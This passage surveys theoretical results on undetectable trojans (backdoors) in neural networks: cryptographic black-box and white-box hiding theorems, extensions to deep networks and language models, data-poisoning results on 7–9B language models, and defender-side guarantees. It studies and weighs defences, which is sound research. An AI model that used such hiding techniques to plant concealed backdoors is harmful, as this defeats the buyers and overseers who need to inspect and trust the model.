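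A test's advantage is the difference between the rates at which it flags trojaned and clean networks as trojaned. For every efficient test, this advantage must shrink faster than any fixed power of $1/n$ as the size $n$ grows. If a detector's advantage is at most $\varepsilon$ at every threshold, its AUC is at most $0.5+\varepsilon$. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the AUC is at most 0.51.

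Under the definition, a trojan is detectable if the two groups of networks differ in any efficiently measurable way, even if the difference is an artifact of how the networks were generated.

Goldwasser and colleagues consider black-box testers, which can only feed inputs to the network and observe its outputs, and white-box testers, which see the whole network, including its weights.

### The two kinds of theorem

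The black-box theorem applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. The trojan responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of the secret key can produce. Without the key, no efficient method can find an input on which the trojaned network and the original differ.

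That remains true for someone who can read the weights, so trigger inversion would fail against this trojan. Weight analysis might still detect the trojan, because the theorem protects only the trigger, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check inside the network.

The white-box theorems prove that this fact can be hidden too, but only in a narrow class of networks. These networks have one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training fits only the output layer. One version uses cosine activations (random Fourier features) and the other uses ReLU. The attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the hidden weights. The replacement numbers look random but contain a pattern that the attacker can exploit with the key.

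The proof supposes that an efficient test could recognise the finished trojaned networks. Anyone could then check a list of random numbers for the pattern by training a network from them in the agreed way and applying the test. But recognising the pattern is at least as hard as a problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. If they are right, no such test exists, even for a tester who also has the training data.

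For these networks, the theorems rule out detection by any efficiently computable feature of the weights. This includes row averages, norms, singular values, curvature, persistence diagrams and any efficient combination of them. Learning from labelled networks does not help either. A tester who knew the attacker's procedure could efficiently make thousands of trojaned networks with new keys and train a classifier on them, but the whole process would be another efficient test, so the theorems cover it too.

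### Hidden patterns and hard problems

The pattern leaves a trace in the weights, which a tester with unlimited computing time could find. The ReLU version relies on the planted-clique problem, which shows how a trace can exist with no known efficient way to find it. Among a million people, where each pair are friends with probability one half, the largest group of mutual friends will have about 33 members. If 100 people are secretly made mutual friends, checking every possible group would reveal them, but the known efficient algorithms need a hidden group of around 1,000, the square root of the number of people. According to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026), decades of work have produced no efficient algorithm for much smaller groups, and several broad families of algorithms provably fail.

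In the ReLU networks, the hidden pattern is a direction that involves only a few inputs, and the weights vary slightly more than usual along it. This extra variation must be too weak to move a singular value outside the range expected from random weights, since the spectrum would otherwise be an efficient test for the pattern.

The cosine version assumes that even a quantum computer cannot efficiently find approximately the shortest steps between points in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a much faster quantum algorithm for some lattice problems. It works on structured lattices, which have special algebraic properties that make encryption more efficient (Ryan, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, 2026). The cosine theorem relies on arbitrary lattices, without that structure. According to CIRG's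 *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for relying on them. The assumption still stands, though nobody has proved it.

### How much the white-box theorems cover

The theorems cover almost none of the networks that researchers have used to test weight-based detectors, because those networks have trained hidden layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box trojans would survive that training. The guarantee is also asymptotic, so it describes what happens as networks grow but gives no figure for a network of a particular size. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) reports that parts of the cosine version are harder to achieve in practice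 than the theory suggests.

The attacker activates the cosine trojan by adding the key to the input, so anyone who obtains the same input with and without the trigger can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add, in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, that someone without the key can efficiently produce inputs that fool the network better than the trojan's do. Although the trojan is perfectly hidden, it gives the attacker little, because the clean network was already easy to fool.

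### Deeper networks and language models

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* why the proofs are hard to extend to deep pretrained networks. When the honest weights come from a known random distribution, a proof can compare the attacker's weights with that distribution, but the weights of a pretrained network have no such known distribution. Depth adds another difficulty because the trojan's signal has to pass through many layers.

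*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) gets around this by changing what the buyer expects to receive. It proves that backdoors can be undetectable even with white-box access, in networks trained by any method, as long as the honest supplier also obfuscates the finished network. The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that no efficient test can tell which of several programs with identical behaviour it came from. Unlike with the 2022 white-box trojans, seeing triggered inputs does not let others reuse these backdoors.

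This is the broadest of the white-box theorems, but it has little relevance to the networks people exchange today, because indistinguishability obfuscation is far too slow for practical use and ordinary suppliers do not obfuscate their networks. A buyer could also refuse an obfuscated network.

Bogdanov and colleagues avoid obfuscation and allow any number of layers, but they restrict the network in three ways:

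- The first layer is a frozen random matrix that compresses $n$ inputs into a smaller number $m$ of outputs.
- The remaining layers neither shrink nor stretch differences too much, which excludes ordinary ReLU but allows "leaky" ReLU, a variant that scales negative numbers down instead of replacing them with zero.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel values.

Under these conditions, no test can have an advantage above roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, even with unlimited computing time. This part of the theorem needs no unproven assumption. Compressing 10,000 inputs into 100, for example, gives a limit of 0.1, which would still allow an AUC of almost 0.6.

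This trojan also works in the opposite way from an ordinary one, because the attacker can make a large change to any input while leaving the output almost the same. Lattice hardness assumptions are needed only to show that others cannot do this without the key.

Two other works from 2026 study networks closer to those in everyday use. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, Choudhary and colleagues give an undetectability result for pretrained image classifiers, based on the same hard problem as the 2022 ReLU theorem, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) offers experimental evidence that a trojan in modern classifiers can withstand several defences. If the original pretrained network is public, a buyer can still subtract its weights from those of the network they received and see that something has changed. The theory would then have to show that the change looks like honest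 fine-tuning.

### Trojans made by poisoning

Most of the trojans in the experiments came from ordinary data poisoning, and none of these theorems shows that such trojans can be hidden. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoning usually leaves detectable traces, but they cite as evidence the spectral signatures of Tran and colleagues, which come from the training data, not the weights.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoning cannot install a trojan if the rule that decides which inputs are triggers is too hard for a defender to learn from labelled examples. The theorem assumes that this rule influences training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. Training therefore has to learn the rule from those examples, and a defender with equally many labelled examples from the same source can learn it by running the same training.

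Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret. For one rule, the secret was a single position in the text, and the attacker's success rose together with the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule. The other rule was as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem, and both measures stayed at chance.

The theorem is of limited use to a buyer who has only the weights, because it requires labelled examples of triggered inputs. It also concerns reconstructing a known trojan's rule, not deciding whether a network has a trojan. There is thus no general proof that poisoned networks can or cannot be detected from their weights. The argument about raised row averages and the experiments on spare capacity give reasons to expect a trace under certain conditions, but they do not prove that one must exist.

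### When a defender can succeed

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, obtain positive results by giving the defender a particular input to judge. In their game, the attacker chooses a clean function and a distribution of inputs, and the trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker must change the function's answer on the trigger while changing it on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the trojaned function with its trigger, and must decide which from the input and the function's full description.

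With unlimited computing time, the defender's best possible confidence is about

$$1-c\,d\,\varepsilon$$

and never less than one half, which guessing achieves. Here $c$ is a constant and $d$ is the VC dimension of the class of functions, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A more flexible class has a higher VC dimension and gives the attacker more room to hide.

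The defender relearns the function from a sample of its outputs and checks whether the new version matches the original on the suspicious input. The sample has to be large enough to learn from but small enough that it probably misses the inputs the attacker changed. Repeating this and taking a majority vote reduces errors. If the VC dimension $d$ is 100 and the attacker changed one input in a million, samples of about 200,000 inputs give a confidence of at least 99.8%. If the attacker changed one in a thousand, the samples can contain only about 200 inputs, and the bound gives no guarantee. The VC dimension of neural networks grows with their number of weights, so for large networks the guarantee covers only trojans that affect a tiny share of inputs.

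This strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient version exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can efficiently learn from examples. They also prove that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of all reasonably small circuits, which can express any efficient computation. This holds even when the defender is given the triggered input.

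Decision trees are the clearest case in which a trojan must leave a readable trace. Suppose the inputs are random strings of bits and the tree has 1,000 leaves. A random input then has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf 30 or more decisions deep. A trojan that affects extremely few inputs needs very many conditions to single them out, so an input that triggers it almost always follows an unusually long path. The defender only has to measure the path's length, which takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it is based on how the function reached its answer, and they know of few other examples.

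All these guarantees depend on the trigger being random, since an attacker who could choose it freely could make the two cases impossible to tell apart. This is also the least realistic part of the game. The attacker in *BadNets* chose a yellow square because it was distinctive, whereas the theory assumes an attacker who has to make the trojan work for a randomly selected input.

A buyer can also try to disable a trojan without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging a network's outputs over noisy copies of each input removes the effect of triggers much smaller than the noise. Accuracy drops little if the correct answers vary smoothly with the input, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. The buyer can block their white-box trojans more directly, because the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The buyer could supply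 those numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier used them in the agreed procedure. The proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself, and this defense is much harder to apply when the buyer also relies on the supplier to design the training.
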